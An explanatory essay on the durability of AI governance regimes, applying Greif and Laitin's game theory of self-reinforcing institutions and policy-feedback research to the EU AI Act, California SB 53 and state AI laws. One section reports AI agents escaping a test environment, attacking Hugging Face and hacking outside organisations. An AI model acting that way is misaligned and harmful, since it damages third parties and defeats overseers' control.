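# Can AI Governance Regimes Be Designed to Reinforce Rather Than Erode Themselves?

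## The rules at issue and what it means for them to last

An AI governance regime is a set of rules on the development or use of artificial intelligence, and the agencies and company practices that carry them out. Colorado enacted one of the first broad AI statutes in the United States in May 2024 and repealed it two years later, before any of its duties had taken effect. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and software agents, began on 2 August 2025, and the power to enforce them followed a year later, both on schedule.

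Why did one set of rules fall and the other hold, and could the people who drafted them have done anything about it? One possible answer is that a rule, once in operation, can create groups that want to keep it or groups that want it gone. The two cases are not a clean test of that idea. Colorado's Act concerned discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, while the European duties concern the models themselves. Colorado's governor also signed the replacement less than seven weeks before the Act was due to take effect, according to the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. And the EU has postponed other parts of the same AI Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. Still, the question is a practical one for many legislators. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills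 in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026).

### The instruments

Several of these rules start from a measurement of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. A developer runs these calculations over a large body of data to adjust the model's internal numbers. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; chip performance, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed. A data centre that sustains 10^19 operations a second (a one followed by nineteen zeros) performs 10^25 of them in about twelve days.

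The law determines which calculations count. Published estimates usually include only the final pre-training run, the long phase in which a model acquires its general knowledge. The EU also counts fine-tuning (later training for particular purposes) and generating synthetic data, according to the European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. A developer therefore needs to know the counting rule as well as the number.

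A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model above that line has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The Commission can also decide to put a model below the line in the same class. The provider, roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must notify the Commission and then assess and reduce the risks. In early 2025 the Commission estimated that a training run of this size cost tens of millions of euros. The threshold appeals to regulators partly because that cost means it spares universities and small companies. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that a developer can estimate compute before training and a regulator can verify it afterwards. The article treats the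 threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because compute is only loosely related to capability and even more loosely to danger.

A licensing rule forbids an activity until an authority permits it, so the company must wait if the authority does nothing. Under a duty to notify, the company may carry on in the meantime. In October 2022, the US Department of Commerce began requiring exporters to apply for a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. A licence to train or release a model would put the duty to apply on the developer instead.

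A transparency statute requires companies to disclose what they are doing about a risk but lets them decide most of what that is. One example is California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and is archived in full as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Developers above that threshold with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, while the EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

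The plan that California requires is a legal version of the safety frameworks that companies already had. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards follow. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is an example that the company imposed on itself. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The statute makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework. The developer still largely decides what the framework says, and can rewrite it if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

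Most of these duties fall on the same few firms. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI industry into seven groups that a law could target, from chip designers to end users. Every example above except the chip licence targets model developers. Colorado's Act also covered employers, lenders and others who use AI systems to make decisions about people.

### Four meanings of "lasting"

A rule can remain in force even if no one enforces it, it no longer covers the systems it was meant to cover, and it does not reduce harm. Legal force, enforcement, coverage and effect on harm should therefore be assessed separately, and the results differ for the EU's general-purpose model duties.

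The text has been in force since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not compel anyone to comply. By its own account, it can now request information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safety measures, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. Enforcement is real but mild. The Commission's AI Office, which is responsible for it, regards "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the first tool of choice and keeps the powers for cases where talking is not enough. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models started with only 36 staff.

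It is less certain which models the rules cover. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubt about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives grounds for this doubt because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Commission, however, holds that a provider must notify it while a top-tier model is still in development. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also names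 AI acting outside human control among the risks the rules address. California's SB 53 avoids this gap by requiring a large developer's framework to address catastrophic risk from the internal use of models it has not released.

Harm is the hardest of the four to judge. The attack on Hugging Face happened while both the EU duties and SB 53 were in force. California sued OpenAI over it in November 2026, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored its internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, the rules failed to prevent much of what their drafters feared. They may still have reduced the number of incidents, but nobody has observed how many there would have been without them.

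A regime lasts if its text stays in force, an authority acts on breaches, and its coverage keeps up with the systems it was meant for. Reducing harm is the reason to want a regime to last, but it is better left out of the definition. The definition requires more than staying on the statute book because legislators can make almost any law safe from repeal by removing whatever costs anyone money, and a law that survives that way has not lasted in a sense worth studying.

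### How regimes erode

Erosion is the weakening of a regime, and it takes several forms:

- Repeal. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold in effect anywhere, and President Trump revoked the order on entering office.
- Delay. The EU moved the start of its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those embedded in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028.
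- Narrowing. New York's RAISE Act, a statute on the most capable models, ended up narrower and less punitive than the bill the legislature had passed in June 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.
- Non-enforcement. Colorado's Attorney General said he would not enforce the state's original AI Act in the summer of 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports.
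- Loss of relevance. Better algorithms have been worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months, by an estimate that *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites, so a fixed threshold can come to miss models as capable as those it once caught.

In practice, one episode often combines several of these. New York's amendments also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bill that repealed Colorado's Act replaced it with a different set of duties, so "repeal" is accurate but incomplete. In the US, federal law can also displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. The executive can put pressure on states even without a new federal statute. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to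 challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Some changes that look like erosion are closer to maintenance. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. Keeping the original date might have damaged the law more than moving it. The 10^25 threshold was also under review in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Raising it would mean fewer models were covered. Whether that weakened the regime would depend on whether the drafters had meant to cover the models that dropped out.

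### Some game theory

Repeal, non-enforcement and compliance are all choices people make. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what others choose. The parties, called players, would include developers, regulators and legislators in an AI regime, but two flatmates who share a kitchen are enough to introduce the terms.

Each week each flatmate either cleans or does not. Cleaning costs the person who does it 4 units of effort and is worth 3 units to each of them. What a player ends up with is the payoff:

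| | The other cleans | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| You clean | 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| You do not | 3 | 0 |

A best response is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Here, each flatmate's best response is always to leave the mess, which yields 3 rather than 2 if the other cleans and 0 rather than −1 if the other doesn't. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which everyone is playing a best response, so nobody gains by changing only their own choice. In a single week, the only equilibrium is for both flatmates to leave the mess and get 0, though each would get 2 if both cleaned.

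But they meet again next week, which makes this a repeated game. Suppose each of them cleans for as long as the other always has, and stops for good after the first lapse. Lapsing brings 3 this week and nothing afterwards; keeping to the rule brings 2 every week. Which is better depends on the discount factor, written δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. Keeping to the rule is worth

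2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ),

and this is at least 3 whenever δ is at least 1/3. Flatmates who expect to stay for a while will usually meet that condition. One who is moving out on Sunday has a δ close to zero and will skip the cleaning.

When the condition holds, the house rule is self-enforcing, meaning that each player does best by following it, given what they expect the other to do. If each expects the other never to clean, never cleaning is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. Whether the rule lasts also depends on the payoffs. If the kitchen gets greasier and cleaning costs 5 units instead of 4, mutual cleaning yields only 1 a week and δ must be at least 2/3. Flatmates with a δ of 1/2, who had been keeping the rule, would now break it. But regular cleaning also stops the grease from building up. If that brought the cost down to 3.5, the rule would hold for any δ above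 1/6, even for flatmates who were too impatient to keep it at the start.

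## Self-enforcing and self-reinforcing institutions

On any one day, the flatmates have to take the grease in their kitchen as given, and it determines how much effort cleaning takes. Over a year, the amount of grease depends on how often they have cleaned. In *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, Greif and Laitin (2004) used conditions like this, which are fixed in the short run but change with people's behavior over time, to build a general account of how institutions last and fail. They wanted to resolve a difficulty in the game theory of institutions.

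### Why an equilibrium seems unable to change from within

If an institution is an equilibrium, nobody in it gains by changing course alone. It therefore seems that the institution can end only if an outside event, such as an invasion or a new technology, changes the payoffs. For this reason, game theorists mostly studied how institutions respond to outside shocks.

Historical institutionalists, political scientists who trace institutions over decades, had nearly the opposite problem. Many explained new institutions by "critical junctures", short periods in which old arrangements break down and people build new ones. This made change easy to explain, but as Kathleen Thelen, a political scientist of this school, pointed out, it left unclear what kept the new institutions going.

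Game theorists usually divide the features of a situation into parameters, which are set from outside, and variables, which the institution determines. Payoffs, the discount factor and the number of players are parameters, while people's behaviour is the main variable. Greif and Laitin add the quasi-parameter, a condition that the institution changes slowly, in steps too small to alter anyone's behaviour at the time. The grease in the cleaning rule example is a quasi-parameter. An analyst treats it as fixed when asking whether people will follow the rule this year, and as changeable when asking about the next twenty years.

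An institution reinforces itself when the behaviour it produces changes quasi-parameters so that the behaviour becomes self-enforcing in a wider range of situations. It undermines itself when those changes narrow the range. The range can be one of discount factors, as in the kitchen example, where regular cleaning let even less patient flatmates keep the rule. It can also be one of wealth levels or outside threats.

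On these definitions, present compliance is weak evidence about a rule's future, because people can follow a rule perfectly while the range of conditions in which they would follow it shrinks. As the range shrinks, a smaller outside shock is enough to break the rule. Greif and Laitin add that an institution that constantly undermines itself must eventually fail, and that one that lasts must at least keep its range from shrinking. The first claim strictly holds only if the shrinkage doesn't tail off, since a range that narrows by ever smaller amounts might never exclude the conditions people actually face.

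The paper gives three reasons why people don't adjust their behaviour as conditions shift. People rarely know each other's payoffs, so they rely on the established rule to predict what others will do. Attention is scarce, and a rule is useful partly because it saves people from rethinking each choice. And someone who notices a change can't be sure that others will switch to the same new behaviour. So change tends to look sudden even when its causes have built up slowly, and in a crisis everyone sees at once that the old behaviour no longer benefits them.

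### Venice and Genoa

The paper's main evidence is a comparison of two medieval trading cities, Genoa and Venice. Genoa's strongest clans set up a joint government around 1096 to profit from trade. Venice was older, and its clans had fought for centuries over the office of Doge, the city's head. Byzantine and Muslim naval power declined in the eleventh century, giving both cities new opportunities for trade. Both had oligarchies that chose their own leaders and held them to the law. Yet Venice maintained political order even after its trade with the Far East declined, while Genoa repeatedly fell into civil war.

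Elected consuls, who represented the main clans, ran Genoa until 1194. Control of the consulate was valuable, and each of the two leading clans expected the other to seize it by force if it could. They kept the peace because each was strong enough to deter the other. But peace made the city richer and therefore more worth seizing, so the clans armed. They bought and fortified land to dominate their quarters, built networks of clients, and taught their members to avenge insults to the clan's honour.

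From 1154 an outside threat hid the problem. Emperor Frederick Barbarossa was trying to regain control of northern Italy, which gave the clans a reason to cooperate. They acquired overseas possessions, and Genoa grew richer still. In 1164 civil wars in Germany drew Barbarossa away, and the outside threat fell back to its level before 1154. The clans had kept the peace at that level before, but this time they went to war. Greif and Laitin attribute the difference to the wealth, arms and clan loyalties that had built up while the clans were cooperating. This is a good natural comparison, though other things could also have changed over the decade.

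In 1194 a later emperor, who needed Genoa's navy, pressed the clans to let the city hire an outsider, the podestà, for one year as military commander, judge and administrator. He brought his own soldiers, and if one clan tried to take over, he would fight on the other's side. His threat was credible because the city paid his high wage only at the end of the term, and a clan that had seized power would have no reason to pay him. Each podestà was chosen by a committee from the city's neighbourhoods that was too large for any clan to dominate.

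This arrangement was self-enforcing and brought a period of stability and growth. But it kept the peace by balancing the clans' forces, so every clan still had a reason to strengthen its own. Families joined by contract into larger clan-like groups called *alberghi*, and by the fifteenth century about thirty of these dominated the city. The clans' patronage also helped the common people, the *popolo*, to organise as a faction, and in the long run no podestà could maintain the balance.

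The Venetian clans kept the peace in a different way. Each expected all the others to unite against any clan that tried to take over, and the rules gave every clan a reason to help stop it. These rules limited what the Doge could hand out and divided the profits of government among all the important clans, whatever their strength. From 1172 the Doge could not act against his councillors' advice. The choice of a new Doge began with thirty men drawn by lot from the Great Council, in which all adult nobles were eligible to sit. Nine more rounds of lot and delegation followed before an assembly approved the candidate. No family could have two members on the same committee, and nobody could vote on a relative.

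Under these rules, clans had little reason to invest in fortified houses or private followings, because neither increased a clan's share. The less powerful the clans became, the easier the rules were to sustain. Wealth grew in Venice as it had in Genoa, but in Venice it gave every clan more to protect. The ruling group also admitted rising non-noble families several times, which removed one source of opposition.

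Greif and Laitin leave open why the two cities adopted different institutions. They suggest that Venice may have started with a series of able leaders, the inherited office of Doge and a more equal balance between clans. If so, Genoese reformers might not have been able to copy the Venetian rules. The comparison is evidence that rules with similar immediate effects can have opposite long-run effects, but it is weaker evidence that drafters can choose which long-run effects they get.

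A second pair of cases concerns social cleavages, the divisions along which people vote and organise. In Nigeria the federal government shared out oil revenue through the states, and a group that could show it was distinct from the one running its state had a claim to a state of its own. The three regions at independence became twelve states and then, by 1999, thirty-six, almost every one dominated by a single tribal group. Organising by tribe brought in revenue, which kept tribal divisions sharp. In Estonia, young Russian-speakers had good reasons to learn Estonian and assimilate, so the paper predicted, but did not show, that the division between the two nationalities would weaken. The Nigerian case also shows that a self-reinforcing institution need not be a good one. The government may have created states to weaken a rebellious group, and it probably neither foresaw nor wanted what followed.

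### Two developers and a safety rule

The flatmates were playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the same game makes the idea of a widening or narrowing range exact. Suppose two AI developers have agreed on a safety rule, for instance that neither will release a model before it passes certain tests. In each period each of them complies or defects. The payoffs, to the developer choosing the row, are illustrative:

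| | The other complies | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You comply | R = 3 | S = −3 |
| You defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

T is the payoff from defecting alone, R from mutual compliance, P from mutual defection and S from complying alone. Like the flatmates, both developers comply until the first breach and then defect for ever, a strategy of permanent retaliation. A developer that keeps complying gets

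R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

One that defects gets T once and P in every later period:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives

**δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).**

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the amount the cheat loses in each later period. The threat of retaliation is credible because a developer that expects defection gets 1 by defecting too and −3 by complying. Greif and Laitin derive the same condition with e as the gain from cheating, b as the payoff from mutual cooperation, and P set to zero, so the required discount factor is e / (b + e).

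With the payoffs in the table, the required value is 2/4, or 0.5. Let both developers have a discount factor of 0.7, so they comply. Now suppose that T rises by 0.5 each period, and that each developer looks only at current payoffs and expects them to stay as they are:

| Rises so far | T | Required δ | Value of complying | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.500 | 10.00 | 7.33 |
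| 2 | 6.0 | 0.600 | 10.00 | 8.33 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 0.667 | 10.00 | 9.33 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 0.692 | 10.00 | 9.83 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 0.714 | 10.00 | 10.33 |

An outside observer counting breaches would see none for six periods, then see both developers defect in the seventh. The observer could not have predicted this from the compliance record, even though the margin had been shrinking throughout. Compliance had also become more vulnerable to small shocks. At the start, it would have survived a drop in the developers' discount factor from 0.7 to 0.5, but after five rises a drop to 0.69 would have ended it.

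Reinforcement lowers the required value. If T stays at 5 while R rises from 3 to 4, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the developers would keep the rule even if they became much less patient. This example is favourable because the gain from cheating, T − R, halves. In Greif and Laitin's model that gain stays constant, so T would rise to 6 along with R, and the required value would fall only to 0.4.

The model implies several ways that T and R could change in practice, but how developers actually compete is an empirical question. A rule that stops laboratories from releasing models could itself raise T. If both laboratories keep improving their unreleased models, the gap between what a defector could sell and what its rival is selling widens every period. A good safety record could also raise T. If compliance makes customers trust AI products, a defector can capture a larger market, much as peace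 made Genoa more worth seizing. Fines and lost customers would lower T. R rises if testing gets cheaper with experience, or if customers and insurers start to reward compliance, and it falls if tests become slower and more expensive as models improve.

T could also rise for reasons unrelated to the rule. Chips and algorithms improve anyway, and if that makes defection more tempting, the rule has not undermined itself, even if it fails. Gerschewski (2021), in *Explanations of Institutional Change*, argues that scholars should distinguish the source of change from its speed. They have concentrated on sudden shocks from outside and gradual change from within, and so have neglected gradual pressure from outside. Cheaper computation is one such pressure. When an AI rule weakens, it is worth asking whether the temptation to defect would have grown without the rule.

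The condition assumes that each developer sees a breach immediately. If a breach stays hidden for one extra period, the defector collects T twice, and the required discount factor becomes the square root of the old one. With the original payoffs, it rises from 0.5 to 0.707, so two developers with a discount factor of 0.7 would not keep the rule even at the start.

### Rising benefits and rising support

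The political scientist Paul Pierson had already argued that institutions last because of "increasing returns", meaning that the longer an institution operates, the harder it becomes to switch to an alternative. In earlier work on why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher struggled to cut the welfare state, he found that the constituencies which had planned around its programmes had grown over time.

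Greif and Laitin admire that study, but they object that a growing benefit need not produce growing support. An analyst has to explain why people first supported the programme, and then show which of those conditions has changed. The formula illustrates their objection. Suppose R rises from 3 to 4, so both developers do better under the safety rule than before, while T rises from 5 to 8. The required discount factor rises from 0.5 to 4/7, or about 0.57, so the rule is harder to sustain even though it has become more valuable to everyone who keeps it. Doubling all the payoffs would leave the required discount factor unchanged.

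Their example of the reverse is social security. A public pension helps people live longer and gives them less reason to have children who will look after them in old age. Both effects raise the number of old people relative to young ones, so each worker has to fund more pensioners and the expected returns from the scheme fall. But support for the scheme grows, because more of the population depends on it. By the paper's definition, the institution is reinforcing itself while becoming a worse deal. The argument holds other things equal, and the paper presents no data for it. A scheme that became expensive enough could presumably lose young supporters faster than it gained old ones.

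They also disagree with Pierson about where negative feedback comes from. He treated it as coming from outside the institution, whereas they hold that the same institution usually produces stabilising and destabilising effects at once. One of their examples comes from the political scientist Jonah Levy's work on France. As the French state took charge of directing the economy, local business associations withered. When the left tried in the 1980s to revive the economy from the bottom up, it found no organised business partner to work with. They suggest that Pierson might have called this increasing returns to state control. They see the number of local associations as a quasi-parameter that slowly fell until the state and business could no longer cooperate on development.

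The dispute is narrower than it first looks, because Pierson's welfare study already considered constituencies as well as returns and recognised that negative feedback can build up slowly while an institution is stable in the short term. The game theory adds a requirement to name the condition that is changing. For an AI rule, that means measuring separately how much the rule benefits those under it and how much they would gain by breaking or opposing it. A testing requirement could become less useful as models change, even while more auditors and compliance staff come to depend on it. These payoffs do not determine which of the affected groups organise politically, or how.

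### Foresight, hindsight and many equilibria

Each time T rises in the worked example, the developers assume it will stay at its new level. Suppose instead that both know from the start that T will reach 8 after six rises, and that they expect only mutual defection from then on. In the period just before T reaches 8, they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier period, so the developers never comply. Greif and Laitin prove that, in their own model, cooperation likewise never starts if both players know that the payoff from cooperating will fall every period. Slow undermining followed by sudden failure therefore seems to depend on people not foreseeing it.

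Their main reply is that people often don't foresee this undermining. Full foresight requires calculations that are too demanding for most real situations, and people tend to see their circumstances more as the same game repeating. Sometimes one party notices the undermining but has little reason to tell the others, and the institution collapses when that party acts on what it knows.

That reply is probably weaker for large AI developers than for medieval clans, because developers have the means and motive to forecast competitive conditions. Two other replies suit developers better. First, the unravelling argument depends on a known end date, and uncertainty about the date changes the result. If cooperation has a fixed chance h of ending for good in each period, developers behave as though their discount factor were δ(1 − h). With the original payoffs and a discount factor of 0.7, they keep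 complying as long as h is no more than 2/7, or about 29%. Second, people who foresee trouble can change the institution, as Genoa did when it introduced the podestà. Foresight then leads to repair instead of early defection, provided that someone has the authority to make the change and the parties accept it.

A more damaging objection is that quasi-parameters may be picked in hindsight. Greif and Laitin say that the line between a parameter and a quasi-parameter is not rigid and depends on what the analyst observes. After any collapse, a historian can find something that had been changing beforehand and say that it narrowed the range. Greif and Laitin also apply their definition loosely to Nigeria, where they call the institution self-reinforcing because the quasi-parameter, the population's ethnic mix, does not change. Their definition requires a change that widens the range. They concede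 that a "tautological residue" will remain until someone tests the theory on cases that were not used to build it.

Greif and Laitin do propose a test using marriage records, which their account of Venice and Genoa did not rely on. If Venice's institutions weakened the clans and Genoa's strengthened them, marriages between clans should have become more common in Venice than in Genoa. In a co-written chapter, Greif likewise defends the wider approach as a way to generate predictions that evidence can refute. Another safeguard is to take the quasi-parameter from someone else's theory. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues had argued that a ruler's supporters stay loyal when the ruler needs only a small share of the people with a say in choosing the leader to stay in power. Greif and Laitin observe that people outside the inner group whose support the ruler needs have reason to emigrate. Their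 departure makes the inner group a larger share of those who remain, which weakens its loyalty. The earlier theory already used this ratio, and the direction of the effect follows from it.

Aydinonat and Ylikoski (2021), philosophers of social science, have since given the theory a mixed assessment in *Explaining Institutional Change*. They call the quasi-parameter "ingenious". It separates the equilibrium in a model from the stability of the real institution, and it lets similar causes explain both persistence and change. But they conclude that it does not fully explain change from within. They argue that rational-choice models of institutions tend to miss such change because they leave out so much. The models make all players alike, omit surrounding institutions, and assume that everyone knows what following the rule means. Real rules are ambiguous, and people who claim to be following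 one can gradually change it by how they interpret it. Aydinonat and Ylikoski recommend dropping some of these simplifications, even though the resulting models would apply to fewer cases.

The worked example has only two choices, but a developer under a real AI statute can also comply with a narrow reading of it. For example, it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, so a developer could interpret the Act as excluding that case. A rule could lose much of its content this way while every developer still reported compliance, and the formula would not reflect the loss.

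Greif and Laitin also acknowledge that they did not work out which features of an institution lead it to reinforce itself, which is what a legislator would want to know. Drafters can use the theory to ask whether a proposed rule will widen or narrow the range of conditions under which it is self-enforcing, but the theory doesn't tell them which features to include. An analyst who applies it to an AI rule can reduce the problem of hindsight by naming the quasi-parameter, and the direction in which the rule is expected to move it, before checking whether the rule survived.

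The remaining objection is that repeated games have too many equilibria. As in the kitchen example, permanent mutual defection is always one of them, so the condition for δ shows when developers can sustain compliance, but not whether they will. Greif and Laitin use this multiplicity to explain why institutions persist. When several patterns of behaviour are possible, people have to guess which one others will follow, and the best guide is usually what others did last time. An existing rule therefore tends to persist as long as it remains self-enforcing, even if another pattern would now be better for everyone.

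Conversely, a rule that rests on expectations can fail inside its range if those expectations change. S, the payoff from complying alone, matters here even though it is absent from the condition for δ. Suppose a developer is unsure whether its rival will keep following the permanent retaliation strategy or is about to defect for good. With the original payoffs and a discount factor of 0.7, complying is worth 10 if the rival is reliable and −0.67 if it is not, while defecting is worth 7.33 and 3.33 respectively. The developer will comply only if it is at least 60% confident in its rival. After five rises in T it needs to be 96% confident, though compliance is still an equilibrium. If R rises to 4 with T at 5, 40% is enough. With the original payoffs but S at 0 instead of −3, about 27% would be enough. A rumour is thus likely to make an undermined rule fail some time before it reaches the point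 in the table where it must fail.

This kind of confidence may also grow with use. Greif and Laitin conjecture that many institutions reinforce themselves at first, because people trust an institution more each time others behave as expected. They expect undermining to appear only later, as conditions slowly change. They base this on Genoa alone and offer it as something to test. If they are right, a good first few years would be poor evidence that an AI regime will last.

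The theory is weakest at explaining what replaces a rule that fails. When T = 8, joint compliance is no longer an equilibrium for the two developers, but they need not end up in permanent mutual defection. With a discount factor of 0.7, they could take turns breaking the rule while the other complies. The developer who complies first loses 3 now but expects 8 next time. Alternating is worth about 5.1 in total to that developer, against 3.3 from permanent mutual defection. The calculation cannot determine which pattern they would settle into. Greif and Laitin look to history for the answer, since people usually build new institutions from parts of the old ones. When the consuls' system failed in 1194, the Genoese set the podestà over the same clans, with the same suspicions and norms of revenge, which eventually brought down his office as well.

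## How a policy creates supporters and opponents

The two developers in the worked example exist independently of the safety rule, but real rules can also bring new participants into politics. After the American Civil War, Congress paid pensions to Union veterans and gradually made them more generous. The Grand Army of the Republic, the largest veterans' organisation, gained members as the pensions grew, and it set up a committee in Washington to lobby for more.

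Political scientists call this policy feedback, the effect of an existing policy on the later politics that determine whether it is kept, changed or repealed. E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) gave the first systematic account of how this happens.

### Resources, losses and investments

The process starts with the resources a policy hands out, which include legal powers and access to officials as well as money. Sweden let trade unions run its unemployment insurance funds, which gave workers a reason to join a union. Pierson cites research by Bo Rothstein showing that union membership rose quickly and stayed high in countries with this arrangement. Groups can also recruit members by providing what a policy leaves out. Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, doesn't cover everything, and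 AARP, the main lobby for retired Americans, attracted members partly by selling them insurance for the rest.

People then come to count on what they receive. Most people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, a tendency psychologists call loss aversion, so people who never campaigned for a benefit may still mobilize against a proposal to cut it. When US politicians proposed cuts to Medicare and Social Security, the public pension, in the 1980s and 1990s, older people were the only age group to send a surge of letters to their representatives.

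A policy's benefits win it supporters only if people notice them and know where they come from. The $787 billion stimulus that Congress passed in 2009 went largely to tax cuts, aid to states and repairs to existing roads and pipes. A year later, almost two-thirds of Americans did not believe it had created jobs, according to a Pew survey that Galvin and Thurston cite in *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool*.

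People also make investments that would lose their value if the policy ended. US Social Security pays today's pensions out of today's contributions. If the country switched to a private system, workers would have to save for their own retirement while still paying for their parents' pensions, and Pierson argues that this double payment made privatisation unthinkable under Reagan. In Britain, Labour and Conservative governments had alternated so often in the 1960s and 1970s that no earnings-related public pension had time to mature. Thatcher could therefore shift much of pension provision to the private sector.

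Pierson took the conditions for this kind of lock-in from economists' work on technology: high set-up costs, skills that improve with use, advantages from doing what others do, and expectations that come true because people act on them. A rule that makes a company build a testing laboratory and retrain its engineers meets at least two of these conditions, while one that only requires a short annual form meets hardly any.

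Costs can mobilise people in the same way. In the early 1970s Congress passed regulatory laws that each applied to many industries. Executives in those industries discovered that they had common interests and founded or revived bodies such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce.

### How a policy loses support

Most early research on feedback looked at policies that gained support. In 2015 the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver took up Greif and Laitin's idea of self-undermining and described three ways a policy in a democracy can build pressure against itself.

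A policy can create opponents when an organised group suffers losses it did not expect. The group may have accepted later losses in exchange for early benefits, and the losses turned out larger than expected, or nobody may have worked out what a last-minute compromise would do. Newer policies can also interact badly with the old one. For example, a coalition of farmers, manufacturers and environmentalists initially backed European support for biofuels. As the effects on land use and food prices became clearer, part of the coalition turned against the policy, and the EU reduced its support without ending it.

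Opposition can also come from ordinary voters. They rarely organise against a policy, but they dislike losses, and a politician looking for votes can draw attention to those losses. For this to happen, voters must be able to see the losses and connect them with the policy, and some politicians must gain by making that connection. This is more likely when parties are polarised, because each side wants to discredit what the other has enacted.

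The third mechanism is the growth of alternatives to the policy. An unpopular policy can survive for years because nobody has a workable replacement. Those who lose most from the policy have a reason to fund the search for one, and they are more likely to find it if expertise is spread across several institutions instead of held by a small circle committed to the existing policy. Failed attempts to repair the policy also encourage people to look for more drastic alternatives.

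Jacobs and Weaver stress that a policy can gain and lose support at the same time, and that its survival depends on the balance. In *Limiting Policy Backlash*, Patashnik (2019) examines the extreme negative case, backlash, which he defines as mobilisation against a policy, during or after its enactment, that weakens its supporters and makes it less likely to become entrenched. Backlash can arise from material losses or from a belief that the policy shows too little respect for a group's values or status. Even when it does not end in repeal, it affects which side has the advantage in later disputes over the policy.

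A reform can also fail to take hold without much opposition. Patashnik and Zelizer point out that the coalition behind a reform may break up after it wins, because its members stop putting effort into it. The reform's survival then depends on whether it can keep the old coalition together or create a new one.

### Concentrated costs, diffuse benefits

Suppose a rule costs ten companies $10 million a year each and is worth $2 a year to each of 100 million people. Its benefits total $200 million a year, twice its costs. Suppose a $1 million campaign would raise the chance of repeal by 20 percentage points. The campaign would save each company an expected $2 million in the first year alone, so any one of them should run it even if the other nine contribute nothing. A citizen who paid for an equally effective campaign to keep the rule would protect an expected 40 cents of their own benefit in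 that year.

The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everyone in a group enjoys what the group wins, whether or not they helped, so each member of a large group does best by leaving the work to others. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake overcome this problem more easily. Large groups usually need what Olson called a selective incentive, a benefit that only those who join get, such as AARP's insurance.

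The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether a few people or many bear the costs, and whether a few or many benefit:

| | A few bear the costs | Many bear the costs |
|---|---|---|
| **A few benefit** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as unions and employers do over labour law | Client politics: the beneficiaries lobby and hardly anyone resists, as with many farm subsidies |
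| **Many benefit** | Entrepreneurial politics: organised opponents face an unorganised public, as with pollution limits | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise, as with universal pensions |

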